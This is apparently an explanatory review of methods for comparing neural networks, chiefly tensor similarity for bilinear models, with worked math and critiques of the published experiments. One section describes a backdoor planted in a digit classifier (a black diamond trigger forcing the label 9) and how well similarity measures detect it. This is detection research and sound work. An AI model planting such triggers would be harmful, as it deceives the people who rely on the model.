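Some tools still attempt the exact problem, although they sometimes run out of time. They work with a bounded region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given image by at most a small amount per pixel. For each layer, they calculate limits on the neurons' outputs for inputs in that region. If the limits at the last layer are tight enough, the tool has proved that the two networks agree within the tolerance across the region. If not, it can divide the region and try again.

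VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues presented in 2024, also calculates limits on the difference between the two networks at every layer. Suppose two corresponding neurons compute 1.00·x and 0.98·x, with x between 0 and 1. Their separate output ranges, 0 to 1 and 0 to 0.98, would allow a difference of as much as 1, but the actual difference is 0.02·x, which is never more than 0.02. Tracking differences works best when neurons in the same position have similar weights, as they do after light pruning. Shuffling one network's neurons would remove much of the advantage, so an efficient proof of equivalence can depend on the arbitrary ordering of neurons, as matrix similarity does.

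The researchers compared original networks with pruned versions, some of which had been trained further. Each query covered one pair of networks and one region. The table gives the number of queries for which VeryDiff and α,β-CROWN, a leading general-purpose verifier, each proved equivalence.

| Networks | What the tools had to prove | VeryDiff | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | outputs within a tolerance | 150 | 121 |
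| Handwritten digits | outputs within a tolerance | 352 | 175 |
| Particle physics | same label wherever the original is confident | 77 | 18 |

The last row covers larger regions of inputs, but the guarantee applies only where the original network's confidence exceeds a threshold. For some networks the tools succeeded only when the threshold was 99.99999 per cent, so the guarantee covered few inputs. α,β-CROWN was better at finding inputs on which networks disagree.

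All of these networks are tiny compared with language models. The standard collision-avoidance networks have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. In 2021, Teuber and colleagues cited two digit classifiers with 64 input pixels and a total of 84 ReLU neurons as an example of what an earlier method could handle. Formal verification is useful for checking a compressed copy of a small network in a safety-critical system, but these results give no reason to expect a proof that two language models agree on every prompt.

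### How the measures compare

No measure meets every requirement. In the table below, "activations" refers to CKA and similar scores, and the entries for tensor similarity describe the properties that follow from its definition for multilinear models.

| Requirement | Outputs | Activations | Raw weights | Aligned weights | Congruity | Tensor similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of a dataset | no | no | yes | only if the alignment uses no data | no | yes, with a fixed Gaussian weighting |
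| Ignores changes that preserve the function | yes | some of them | no | known ones, if the search succeeds | some of them | yes |
| Practical for large networks | yes | yes | yes | yes, but the alignment is approximate | if one knows which parts are irrelevant to the task | only for multilinear models |
| Falls gradually as functions diverge | yes, on the sample | not reliably | no | not reliably | no, it compares algorithms | yes |
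| Locates a difference | by input and output | by layer | by weight | by neuron and layer | by task or token | by output |
| Reacts to changes that matter | if the sample triggers them | unevenly | unreliably | unreliably | if they alter the algorithm on the sample | if they have enough weight in the Gaussian average |
| Level of description | function on the sample | arrangement of activations | individual weights | weights, apart from chosen symmetries | algorithm, at a chosen level of detail | function on all inputs |

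## How does tensor similarity compute a comparison from the weights alone?

The hardness results for exact equivalence concern ReLU networks, whose functions can bend in an enormous number of places. Polynomials have no such bends. Three coefficients determine the value of 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂² for every input, and two polynomials that agree on every input have the same coefficients. We can therefore compare two networks that compute polynomials on all inputs by comparing two finite lists of numbers. Tensor similarity makes this comparison using numbers it gets from the weights.

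### From weights to a table of coefficients

The simplest network of this kind is a single bilinear layer, which has three weight matrices:

f(x) = D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

A bilinear layer is the gated feed-forward layer of many current language models without its activation function. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) recommended such layers to interpretability researchers because a three-way table of numbers describes them completely.

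Take a layer with two inputs, one hidden neuron and one output. If L = (1, 2), R = (3, 1) and D = 1, the layer computes

(x₁ + 2x₂)(3x₁ + x₂) = 3x₁² + 7x₁x₂ + 2x₂²

Multiplying each weight in L by each weight in R gives a table of how strongly each pair of inputs contributes:

| | x₁ from R | x₂ from R |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ from L | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ from L | 6 | 2 |

A layer with several outputs has one such table for each. With several hidden neurons, each entry is a sum over the neurons h:

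A_ijk = Σ D_ih · L_hj · R_hk

Here i indexes the output, and j and k index the two inputs. A tensor is a table with any number of directions. A list has one, a matrix has two, and A has three.

This step already removes some weight-space symmetries. Reordering the neurons changes only the order of the terms in the sum. Multiplying a neuron's weights in L by 10 and dividing its weights in D by 10 leaves every product the same. If two identical neurons replace one and each contribute half as much, their contributions add up to the original entry.

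So far, every term has been a product of two inputs, so the layer gives the same output for x and −x. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) includes biases by appending a constant 1 to the input. With the input (1, x), the weights L = (1, 1) and R = (3, 1) give (1 + x)(3 + x) = 3 + 4x + x², which has a constant and a linear term. The appended 1 also allows connections that skip a layer, because x₁ can be written as the product of 1 and x₁.

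### One table per function

The table still depends on the order of L and R, which doesn't affect the output because multiplication gives the same result in either order. If we swap L and R in the first example, the entries 1 and 6 trade places, and the cosine similarity between the old and new tables is only 25/50 = 0.5.

To remove this difference, we split the table into a symmetric part, in which opposite entries are equal, and an antisymmetric part, in which they have opposite signs:

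| Pair of inputs | Original entry | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₁ | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| x₁, x₂ | 1 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| x₂, x₁ | 6 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| x₂, x₂ | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The antisymmetric part contributes −2.5x₁x₂ + 2.5x₂x₁ = 0. Pearce and colleagues give a short general proof. If N is an antisymmetric matrix, then xᵀNx is a single number and so equals its own transpose:

xᵀNx = xᵀNᵀx = −xᵀNx

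The antisymmetric part adds 0 to the output, because its contribution equals its own negative. We can therefore discard it, and the layers before and after the swap then have identical tables.

Symmetrising also identifies equivalent layers that no reordering or rescaling could match. Suppose one layer computes x₁² − x₂² with two neurons, one for each square, and another uses a single neuron that computes (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Matrix similarity does not apply to this pair, because the layers have different numbers of weights. The two layers have the same symmetrised table, with entries 1 and −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere.

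Two layers that compute the same function always have the same symmetrised table, because the function's values determine every entry. For functions made only of products of two inputs, the formula is

A_jk = ( f(e_j + e_k) − f(e_j) − f(e_k) ) / 2

where e_j is the input with a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. In the example, f(1, 1) = 12, f(1, 0) = 3 and f(0, 1) = 2, so the entry for x₁ and x₂ must be (12 − 3 − 2)/2 = 3.5.

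This correspondence between polynomials and symmetric tables, called polarisation, holds for every degree. A polynomial of degree n has a table with n directions, and symmetrising averages each entry over all n! orders of its indices. For example, the table for x₁²x₂ has the entry 1/3 at positions (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 1) and (2, 1, 1). Terms of lower degree are multiplied by a constant input of 1 until they reach degree n.

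### The score and its guarantee

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues define tensor similarity as the cosine between two such tables:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ · ‖B‖)

The brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies two tables to get a single number, and ‖A‖ is the square root of ⟨A, A⟩. A metric specifies how much each combination of entries counts in the inner product. With the simplest metric, we symmetrise both tables, multiply matching entries and add up the products.

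For a single layer, the score is 1 if and only if one function is a positive multiple of the other. One direction follows from polarisation, since if f = λg for some positive λ, then A = λB after symmetrising, and the cosine is 1. The other direction uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which ⟨A, B⟩ is never larger than ‖A‖ · ‖B‖. To see when the two are equal, we can scale both tables to length 1 and calculate the squared distance between them:

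‖ A/‖A‖ − B/‖B‖ ‖² = 1 + 1 − 2·sim(A, B)

If the score is 1, the distance is 0, so A and B differ only by a positive factor, as do f and g. The proof works for any metric under which only the zero table has length 0. It doesn't cover a network that always returns 0, because computing the score would require dividing by zero.

The same factor λ has to fit every output. Doubling all of a classifier's logits keeps the score at 1, but adding 5 to all of them generally lowers the score below 1, even though the softmax probabilities don't change. The guarantee therefore applies to the logits rather than the probabilities.

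The guarantee covers inputs that no test set contains. Suppose one corner pixel is 0 in all available images, and fine-tuning adds a term that multiplies this pixel by another. The outputs on those images stay the same, but the table has a new entry, so the score is below 1. The extra neuron ReLU(x − 1000), which is 0 for x up to 1000, has no counterpart in these networks because they compute polynomials, and a polynomial that is 0 on a whole interval is 0 everywhere.

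### Weighting the inputs by a bell curve

The guarantee does not establish what scores below 1 mean. Under the simplest metric, x₁² and x₂² have a similarity of 0 because their tables have no nonzero entry in the same place. Mathematicians have long compared polynomials this way. *Positivity-preserving extensions of sum-of-squares pseudomoments over the hypercube* (2020) identifies the method as the apolar inner product, also known as the Bombieri or Fischer inner product. Under the definition in *Inequalities for rank-two permanents and finite free convolutions* (2026), any two different products of variables have an apolar inner product of 0.

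But the outputs of x₁² and x₂² are not unrelated in every sense, since neither is ever negative. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore use a second metric, chosen so that the inner product of two tables equals the average product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs. For two polynomials made of products of two inputs, this average is

E[f(x)g(x)] = 2⟨A, B⟩ + tr(A) · tr(B)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the simple inner product from before and tr, the trace, is the sum of a table's diagonal entries.

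To derive this, write out both functions as sums and multiply them:

E[f(x)g(x)] = Σ A_ij · B_kl · E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ]

The average of a product of four Gaussian variables with mean 0 follows from a theorem that Leon Isserlis published in full in 1918. Munthe-Kaas, Verdier and Vilmart (2025), in *A short proof of Isserlis' theorem*, state the case of four variables as

E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] = E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ] + E[xᵢxₖ]E[xⱼxₗ] + E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₖ]

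The inputs are independent with variance 1, so each average on the right is 1 if its two indices are equal and 0 otherwise. The first term is nonzero only if i = j and k = l, so it uses only the diagonal entries of both tables and sums to tr(A) · tr(B). The second requires i = k and j = l, which gives ⟨A, B⟩. The third pairs A_ij with B_ji, which also gives ⟨A, B⟩ because B is symmetric.

For x₁² and x₂², ⟨A, B⟩ is 0 and both traces are 1:

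| | 2⟨A, B⟩ | Product of traces | Total | Direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² with x₂² | 0 | 1 | 1 | E[x₁²] · E[x₂²] = 1 |
| x₁² with itself | 2 | 1 | 3 | E[x₁⁴] = 3 |
| x₂² with itself | 2 | 1 | 3 | E[x₂⁴] = 3 |

The score is 1/√(3 · 3) = 1/3, which is exactly the cosine similarity of outputs from earlier when the distribution D is Gaussian.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues derive the formula for inputs without the appended constant. The constant isn't random, so it needs separate treatment. For f(x) = c + b·x + xᵀAx and g(x) = c′ + b′·x + xᵀBx, the same calculation gives

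E[f(x)g(x)] = (c + tr(A))(c′ + tr(B)) + b·b′ + 2⟨A, B⟩

For higher degrees, the theorem sums over all ways of pairing the variables. A pair can connect the two tables or lie within one of them. If every term in both polynomials has degree 4, there are eight variables to pair. There are 24 arrangements in which every pair connects the two tables. There are 72 with one pair inside each table, because that pair can be chosen in 6 ways in each table and the remaining variables can be matched across the tables in 2 ways. There are 9 with two pairs inside each table. The 105 arrangements therefore reduce to a formula with only three terms, whose coefficients are 24, 72 and 9.

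Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe the Gaussian metric as stricter than the simple one. For a single layer, however, both give a score of 1 to exactly the same pairs of functions, so they can disagree only about scores below 1. That disagreement can be large. Suppose f adds up the squares of 100 inputs and g adds up the squares of 100 others. The simple score is 0. The Gaussian score is

100² / (2·100 + 100²) ≈ 0.98

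Both outputs are usually close to 100, whatever the inputs are, and this shared average accounts for the whole score. A high Gaussian score below 1 is therefore not evidence that two networks use the same inputs.

In a discussion of their work, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest another possible metric, based on the covariance matrix of a dataset of interest. If the inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the formula becomes 2·tr(AΣBΣ) + tr(AΣ)·tr(BΣ). The score would then reflect which inputs tend to vary together in practice, but it would again depend on a dataset.

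### Deep models without the full table

Stacking bilinear layers gives polynomials of higher degree. The second layer multiplies quantities that already contain products of two inputs, so its outputs can have degree 4, and L layers can reach degree 2^L. These networks are called multilinear models because, if each copy of the input can vary separately, the output is linear in each copy.

The tables quickly become too large to write down. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. For grey images of 32 by 32 pixels, a polynomial of degree 8 has a table with 1,025⁸, or about 10²⁴, entries per output. The network has fewer than a million weights. Its full table is structured as a tree, with one copy of the last layer, two of the middle layer and four of the first.

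The score requires only inner products between full tables, which the method can calculate layer by layer. It keeps a Gram matrix G, whose entry in row i and column j is the inner product of quantity i in network A and quantity j in network B.

1. Start with the inputs. Each input matches only itself, so G is the identity matrix.
2. For the next layer, calculate four matrix products:

   LL = L_A G L_Bᵀ, RR = R_A G R_Bᵀ, LR = L_A G R_Bᵀ, RL = R_A G L_Bᵀ

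3. Combine them into the Gram matrix for that layer's outputs:

   G_new = ½ · D_A (LL ⊙ RR + LR ⊙ RL) D_Bᵀ

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with G_new in place of G. After the last layer, the sum of the diagonal entries is ⟨A, B⟩.

Running the same procedure on A with itself and on B with itself gives the two lengths needed to compute the cosine. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues leave out the factor ½, which cancels in the cosine.

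Step 3 works because the inner product of two products splits into simpler inner products. Suppose a neuron in A multiplies u₁ by u₂ and a neuron in B multiplies v₁ by v₂. Before symmetrising, the table for u₁u₂ contains every entry of u₁'s table times every entry of u₂'s, and the table for v₁v₂ is built the same way. The inner product of these two larger tables is therefore ⟨u₁, v₁⟩ · ⟨u₂, v₂⟩, and G already contains both factors. Symmetrising gives equal weight to the opposite matching, u₁ with v₂ and u₂ with v₁, which the term LR ⊙ RL covers.

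For example, let the first layer of A compute u₁ = x₁² and u₂ = x₂², and let the second layer multiply them to get x₁²x₂². B is the same network with its two hidden quantities swapped, so v₁ = x₂² and v₂ = x₁². After the first layer,

| G | v₁ | v₂ |
|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0 | 1 |
| u₂ | 1 | 0 |

In the second layer, LL and RR are 0 because u₁ doesn't match v₁ and u₂ doesn't match v₂. LR and RL are both 1, so the inner product is ½ · (0 + 1) = ½. Comparing A or B with itself gives LL = RR = 1 and LR = RL = 0, so those inner products are also ½. The score is ½ / ½ = 1. Alignment methods would have to search for the order in which the neurons match, but G contains every possible match at once. The hidden layers can have different widths, since G does not have to be square.

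The compute grows in proportion to the number of layers, whereas the size of the full table grows far faster than exponentially. For layers 256 neurons wide, each step takes fewer than ten multiplications of 256 × 256 matrices, and each of those takes about 17 million multiplications of individual numbers. Dooms and colleagues used Gram matrices of this kind on a single network to find the hidden directions that contribute most to its full table. They could delete about 70 per cent of the directions in their digit network without losing accuracy.

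The published recursion has no trace terms, so for x₁² and x₂² it gives the simple score of 0 rather than the Gaussian score of 1/3. It also symmetrises each layer separately rather than the full table, which weakens the guarantee for deep models. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call the recursive calculation "a very tight approximation" in their summary of the method.

### Attention as a polynomial

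Ordinary attention is not a polynomial because the softmax uses exponentials and division. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, describes two replacements. The simplest squares each dot product between a query and a key. Bilinear attention is slightly more flexible, giving each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplying the two dot products:

weight = (q · k)(q′ · k′)

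If the two dot products are 2 and −3, the attention weight is their product, −6, whereas softmax weights are always positive. The output has degree 5 because two queries, two keys and one value each contribute a factor that is linear in the input. Normalisation is a further obstacle because it divides by the size of its input. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues normalise only once in their own transformer, just before the last matrix, and they divide by a single number calculated from the first token.

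The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) covers TensorLens, a method that represents all the layers of an ordinary transformer as a single tensor. That tensor depends on the input, so comparing two transformers this way would again require choosing inputs.

### Comparing one output or one change

Slice similarity compares only the part of each table that belongs to one output. For the ten-output classifier whose overall score fell to 0.8 when one output changed sign, nine slices score 1 and the tenth scores −1.

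A slice's score doesn't depend on its scale, so every slice can score 1 even when the networks differ. Suppose a network has two outputs of equal size, and fine-tuning triples the second. Both slices still score 1, but the overall score is (1 + 3)/(√2 · √10) ≈ 0.89. The predicted labels may also change, for example if the logits go from 1 and 0.5 to 1 and 1.5.

A slice does not have to be a single output. Pearce and colleagues combine outputs by adding up their tables with chosen weights. For a classifier with the labels "true" and "false", they subtract one table from the other, because only the difference between the two logits affects the probabilities. They then break the resulting symmetric matrix Q down into eigenvectors vᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ:

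xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

Each term measures how strongly the input matches one pattern, regardless of sign. In one test, the right label was "true" if an image resembled a particular handwritten 1 or its negative. The matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector alone was enough to do the task. The same decomposition, applied to the difference between two networks' slices, could help show what has changed as well as which output the change affects.

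Diff similarity compares a network with the change that fine-tuning makes to a model. If C is the model's table before fine-tuning and B is its table afterwards, then Δ = B − C is the table of the function that fine-tuning added. Subtracting raw weights does not give this function, because the weights of a network and its reordered copy can differ even though both compute the same function.

For example, suppose fine-tuning turns x₁² into x₁² + 2x₁x₂, so Δ represents 2x₁x₂. Under the simple metric, Δ has a similarity of 0.94 with another network that computes x₁² + 4x₁x₂, and 0 with the model before fine-tuning. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used a diff from a digit classifier that had just learned to recognise 9 to follow the same change in a separately trained classifier.

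The diff Δ depends on the overall scale of the two models, which tensor similarity ignores. If fine-tuning only doubles every output, B and C have a similarity of 1, but Δ equals C, so every network that is similar to the original model is also similar to the diff.

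## How well does tensor similarity meet the criteria in practice?

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested tensor similarity on small networks, the largest with 2.9 million parameters. In most experiments they compared checkpoints from a single training run and knew what had changed and when. This is a fair test of whether the score falls when a network's function changes, but it is less informative about separately trained networks, where comparing raw weights works worst.

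### A backdoor in a digit classifier

For the backdoor experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues used SVHN, a dataset of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. They converted about 73,000 training images and 26,000 validation images to greyscale. Their classifier compresses each image to 128 numbers, passes these through one bilinear layer with 256 hidden neurons, and produces ten logits. It has no biases or normalisation.

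After ordinary training, the network was trained further on a mixture in which 10 per cent of the images had a small black diamond in the upper right corner and the label 9. It learned to answer 9 for 96 per cent of images with the diamond. It still classified 81 per cent of clean test images correctly, so its accuracy on them did not reveal the backdoor.

The researchers then compared checkpoints from before and after the change, and summarised each measure by a single number:

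gap = (average similarity of pairs on the same side of the change) − (average similarity of pairs that span it)

For example, if pairs on the same side of the change average 0.90 and pairs that span it average 0.66, the gap is 0.24. A measure that is unaffected by the backdoor has a gap of about 0.

| What one compares | Gap | What the tester has to know or have |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 | ordinary test images |
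| Raw weights | 0.15 | the weights |
| Tensors | 0.24 | the weights |
| Tensor slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 | the weights and the target digit |
| Outputs on triggered images | 0.62 | the trigger |

Tensor similarity had the largest gap of the measures that require no knowledge of the attack, but it led raw weights by only 0.09. That lead is no larger than the whole gap for outputs on clean images, which the researchers describe as flat. They also do not report how much each gap varied over repeated runs, or how large a gap the same amount of further training on clean images would have caused. In their forum post, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that raw weights are "not a bad baseline" here.

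Using checkpoints from a single run also favoured the comparison of raw weights. The forum post attributes tensor similarity's lead to the antisymmetric part of the weights, which matrix similarity counts and tensor similarity ignores.

The figure of 0.43 is harder to interpret because the researchers chose the slice for 9 knowing that the attack targeted it, which they say "would be cheating" in a real search. A tester could instead compare all ten slices and look for the largest change. The researchers expect this would point mostly to 9. The backdoor also affected the slice for 4, possibly because 4 and 9 look alike.

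### Forgetting the digit 9

In another experiment, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier in stages of 20 epochs (passes through the data). They started with the digits 0 to 4 and added one digit per stage until they reached 9. In the next three stages, they trained on all ten digits again as a control, then removed 9, then restored it. Networks often lose an ability when the relevant examples are removed from the training data, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

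The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, restarted at every stage, so the control stage shows whether the restart alone changed the network. By tensor similarity, the control stage differed little from the stage before it. Removing 9 caused a clear drop in tensor similarity, and the resulting network resembled the one from before 9 was added. CKA on the logits and matrix similarity changed in the same direction, but much less.

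The clearest result came from the slices for individual digits. The slices for 9 from all stages without that digit were similar to each other, but had a similarity of about 0 with those from the stages that included it. The slices for the other digits barely changed when the researchers removed 9. This is better evidence than the backdoor result that tensor similarity can locate a change, because the researchers compared all ten slices and only the one for 9 showed a drop in similarity.

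They also tested whether the method works between training runs. They trained a second classifier from a different random seed, first without the digit 9 and then with it, and took the difference between its tensors before and after to isolate what it had learned about 9. The similarity between this difference and the original classifier fell when the original forgot 9 and rose when it relearned the digit.

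This result fits an earlier finding by Pearce and colleagues, who trained bilinear classifiers of handwritten digits several times. For each digit, they extracted the input pattern with the largest effect on that digit's logit. The cosine similarity of these patterns between runs was 0.8 to 0.9, so separately trained bilinear networks can have a lot in common that can be read directly from their weights. Both results come from digit classifiers with a single bilinear layer.

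### Modular addition

The third experiment used addition modulo 113. The network had one bilinear layer with 64 hidden neurons, and the researchers trained it for 100,000 steps on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed at chance for a while before jumping to 100 per cent, a delayed improvement called grokking.

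Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into three groups, corresponding to the untrained network, a network that had memorised the training pairs, and the final solution. It also kept changing after the jump in accuracy. The researchers could check this change because the weights show which circles the network places the numbers on. The choice of circles settled only near the end of training, so the network was still reorganising. But the loss was also still falling, so an ordinary training curve already showed that something was changing.

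Tensor similarity can change even if the network's answers and logits stay the same for every possible addition problem, because it counts coefficients that never affect the output. The network receives each number as a list of 113 entries, with a 1 in the position of that number and 0 everywhere else. A bilinear layer has a coefficient for every pair of entries, including pairs of different entries for the same number, such as those marking the first number as 3 and as 7. At least one entry in such a pair is always 0, so its coefficient has no effect. Leaving biases aside, this is true of 25,312 of the 51,076 coefficients for each output, or about half.

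### A small language model

The only deep network in the experiments was a transformer with two layers of bilinear attention and no feed-forward layers. The two matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into logits contained 2.1 million of its 2.9 million parameters. The researchers trained it for five hours on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, and saved 101 checkpoints, with more of them early in training.

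The model kept changing throughout most of training, as measured by how well it predicted the last token of short sequences common in the training text, compared with sequences from held-out text. Tensor similarity divided the checkpoints into several distinct groups. The other measures, which were the cosine similarities of raw weights, of activations on the Pile, and of logits on the Pile and on Gaussian inputs, separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest.

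Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues did not investigate what had changed between the groups, so we can't tell whether tensor similarity detected developments that matter for language or differences on inputs that never occur in text. They also give no timings or numerical comparison for this experiment. Their result shows that the calculation works for a small transformer, but a two-layer model is weak evidence about whether the method scales to larger models.

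The result for Gaussian inputs is surprising because, in theory, tensor similarity with the Gaussian metric equals the cosine of the outputs on such inputs, so the two measures should have shown the same groups. They may have differed because the published recursion leaves out the trace terms of the Gaussian metric and symmetrises each layer separately, or because the transformer normalises its final activations. A finite sample may also miss the inputs that contribute most to the exact average.

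The last of these problems can be severe for polynomials of high degree. Two layers of bilinear attention can reach degree 25, so consider

f(x) = x and g(x) = x + 10⁻¹⁵ · x²⁵

For x between −3 and 3, which covers 99.7 per cent of Gaussian inputs, f and g differ by less than 0.001. A sample of a thousand inputs would almost always give a cosine above 0.99. But x²⁵ grows so fast that at x = 7 the extra term is over a million. Such inputs are extremely rare, but they dominate the exact average:

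E[f·g] ≈ 1.008, E[f²] = 1, E[g²] ≈ 59.5

cos(f, g) ≈ 1.008 / √59.5 ≈ 0.13

The exact Gaussian score can therefore be low even when two networks agree on nearly every Gaussian input. Under the simplest metric, the same two networks have a similarity of almost exactly 1. For deep models, the choice of metric can affect the score more than the difference between the networks does.

### Do Gaussian inputs resemble real ones?

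Even for a single layer, dataset independence is useful only if similarity under the Gaussian weighting reflects similarity on the inputs that interest the tester. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues examined this with a toy task in which a network receives four numbers and must name the position of the second largest. They trained five one-layer bilinear networks on numbers drawn from each of nine distributions. Using 14 checkpoints from each network, they measured how closely tensor similarity tracked the cosine similarity of the outputs on inputs from the training distribution.

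The correlation was above 0.9 for eight of the nine distributions. One of those eight was the standard Gaussian, where theory predicts a close match, so the informative result is that seven of the other eight distributions were above 0.9. The correlation was only 0.61 for the remaining distribution, which had Gaussian numbers in the first three positions and always −10 in the fourth. The fourth number is almost never the second largest, so many of the weights that process it have little influence on the answer, but they still contribute to the tensor.

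Most of these networks had not learned the task well. A bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for x and −x, but the right answer usually changes. For example, the second largest number is in position 2 in (4, 3, 2, 1) but in position 3 in (−4, −3, −2, −1). On six of the distributions, the networks plateaued at about 50 per cent accuracy or, in one case, 39 per cent. They exceeded 90 per cent on the other three. Two of those had correlations above 0.9, and the third was the exception with 0.61.

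A high correlation also only means that the two scores tend to rise and fall together, not that their values are similar. Comparing early checkpoints with late ones makes a high correlation easier to achieve. Real data may resemble the exception more than the other distributions, because photographs often have regions that hardly vary, and a language model receives one of a fixed set of token vectors at each position.

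A reader of the forum post objected that if the score weights all inputs regardless of plausibility, a disproportionate share of the measured difference between language models will come from how they respond to random strings. The transformer in the experiment has 4,096 possible tokens and reads up to 512 at a time, which allows about 10¹⁸⁴⁹ full-length sequences, almost none of which are meaningful text. Gaussian inputs are even further from ordinary use than random strings, because a vector of Gaussian numbers generally doesn't correspond to any token.

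Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues replied that showing differences on random strings is "a feature (not a bug)", and that anyone who disagrees can change the metric, for example by using the covariance of a dataset. The first part of the reply makes sense for someone who wants to know whether fine-tuning changed a model anywhere, but less sense for someone who wants to know whether two models will respond to users in the same way, because two models could give the same answers to every sensible question and still get a low similarity score.

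Conversely, a backdoor that reacts to one particular English phrase may lower the score very little, as with any rare trigger, because the phrase has no special weight among random inputs. A metric based on a dataset would help only if the dataset reflected the trigger. A covariance matrix also records only how pairs of inputs vary together, which is far from a full description of text.

### The same function through different layers

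For a single layer, tensor similarity ignores every change to the weights that preserves the function. The published recursion does not extend this to deeper networks. Take two networks that both compute x₁²x₂². Network A squares each input and multiplies the results. Network B multiplies the inputs and squares the result. Their weight matrices are as follows, with semicolons separating the rows:

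| Matrix | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| L, layer 1 | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| R, layer 1 | (1, 0; 0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| D, layer 1 | (1, 0; 0, 1) | 1 |
| L, layer 2 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| R, layer 2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| D, layer 2 | 1 | 1 |

The recursion starts with the identity matrix and compares the first layers. A has two neurons there and B has one, so each matrix product is a column of two numbers:

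LL = (1; 0), RR = (0; 1), LR = (0; 1), RL = (1; 0)

LL ⊙ RR = (0; 0) and LR ⊙ RL = (0; 0)

The Gram matrix after the first layer is therefore (0; 0), because neither x₁² nor x₂² has a coefficient in common with x₁x₂. Every product in the second layer contains this matrix, so the inner product of the two networks is 0. Comparing A with itself gives ½ and comparing B with itself gives ¼. The score is

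0 / √(½ · ¼) = 0

even though the two networks give the same output for every input. Leaving out the factor ½ in each layer, as the published version does, changes the two lengths but not the result.

The match is lost because full symmetrisation averages over all 24 orders of the four indices in the full tables, while symmetrising one layer at a time averages over only eight. Layer-by-layer symmetrisation can swap the two inputs of any neuron, but it can't move an input from one first-layer product to the other.

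| Positions in the table | A, layer by layer | B, layer by layer | Both, fully symmetrised |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,2,2) and (2,2,1,1) | ½ each | 0 | 1/6 each |
| (1,2,1,2), (1,2,2,1), (2,1,1,2) and (2,1,2,1) | 0 | ¼ each | 1/6 each |

Full symmetrisation would give a score of 1. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid it because it would require writing out the enormous full table and would destroy the layered structure that makes the recursion fast. In their appendix, they limit the comparison to models "of the same decomposition class", meaning models whose full tensors break down into layers in the same way. This does not obviously exclude A and B, since both consist of two bilinear layers, and adding an unused neuron to B would give them the same widths.

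The problem also affects much more ordinary changes. If we replace x₂ with the constant 1 that bilinear networks use for biases, both networks compute x₁², but A squares x₁ in the first layer and B squares it in the second. The score is still 0, although one of the researchers' requirements is that it should not depend on which layers contain a mechanism.

Apart from rounding errors, a score of 1 still proves that two deep networks compute the same function up to a positive factor, because identical tables always give identical outputs. But the recursion can give a score below 1 to two networks that compute the same function, so a lower score no longer proves that their functions differ.

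The recursion can distinguish squaring and then multiplying from multiplying and then squaring, even when both compute the same function. A purely functional score could not, so someone who wants to compare mechanisms might welcome this. But the recursion doesn't measure mechanism consistently either, because it ignores such differences within a single layer. For example, it treats the one-neuron and two-neuron versions of x₁² − x₂² as the same.

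The published experiments cannot show how often this happens in trained networks. All but one used a single bilinear layer. The exception, a transformer experiment, compared checkpoints from the same run, where mechanisms are less likely to appear in different layers. A better test would be to compare deep networks trained from different random seeds and check their scores against exact functional similarity, which can be computed if the networks are small enough for their full tables to be written out.

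### A factor that changes the probabilities

Tensor similarity also does not change when all of a network's outputs are multiplied by the same positive number. This is harmless for a classifier that only reports its top label. But language models usually sample the next token according to its probability, so the scaling affects what they write.

| Logits for three tokens | Probabilities |
|---|---|
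| 2, 1, 0 | 67%, 24%, 9% |
| 6, 3, 0 | 95%, 5%, 0.2% |

If one model's logits are always three times another's, their tensor similarity is 1, but their output probabilities can differ. In one example, the model with the larger logits picks something other than the most likely token one time in twenty, while the other does so a third of the time. The KL divergence between their probabilities is about 0.49. Such models would also have different losses on the same text, and one could be much more overconfident than the other.

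Reporting the ratio of the lengths ‖A‖ and ‖B‖ next to the score would distinguish a model from a more confident copy of itself. The calculation already produces both lengths, and when the score is 1, their ratio is the scale factor that the score leaves out.

### What multilinear models cost

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it only works on multilinear models. How much this matters depends on how well such models perform compared with ordinary ones.

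Replacing the feed-forward layers with bilinear ones seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU, a common gated layer that keeps its activation function, in six-layer language models with about 30 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the loss was 1.337 with bilinear layers and 1.321 with SwiGLU, which needed 6 per cent less training to reach the same loss. But bilinear layers are faster to compute, and after equal training time the losses were 1.337 and 1.336.

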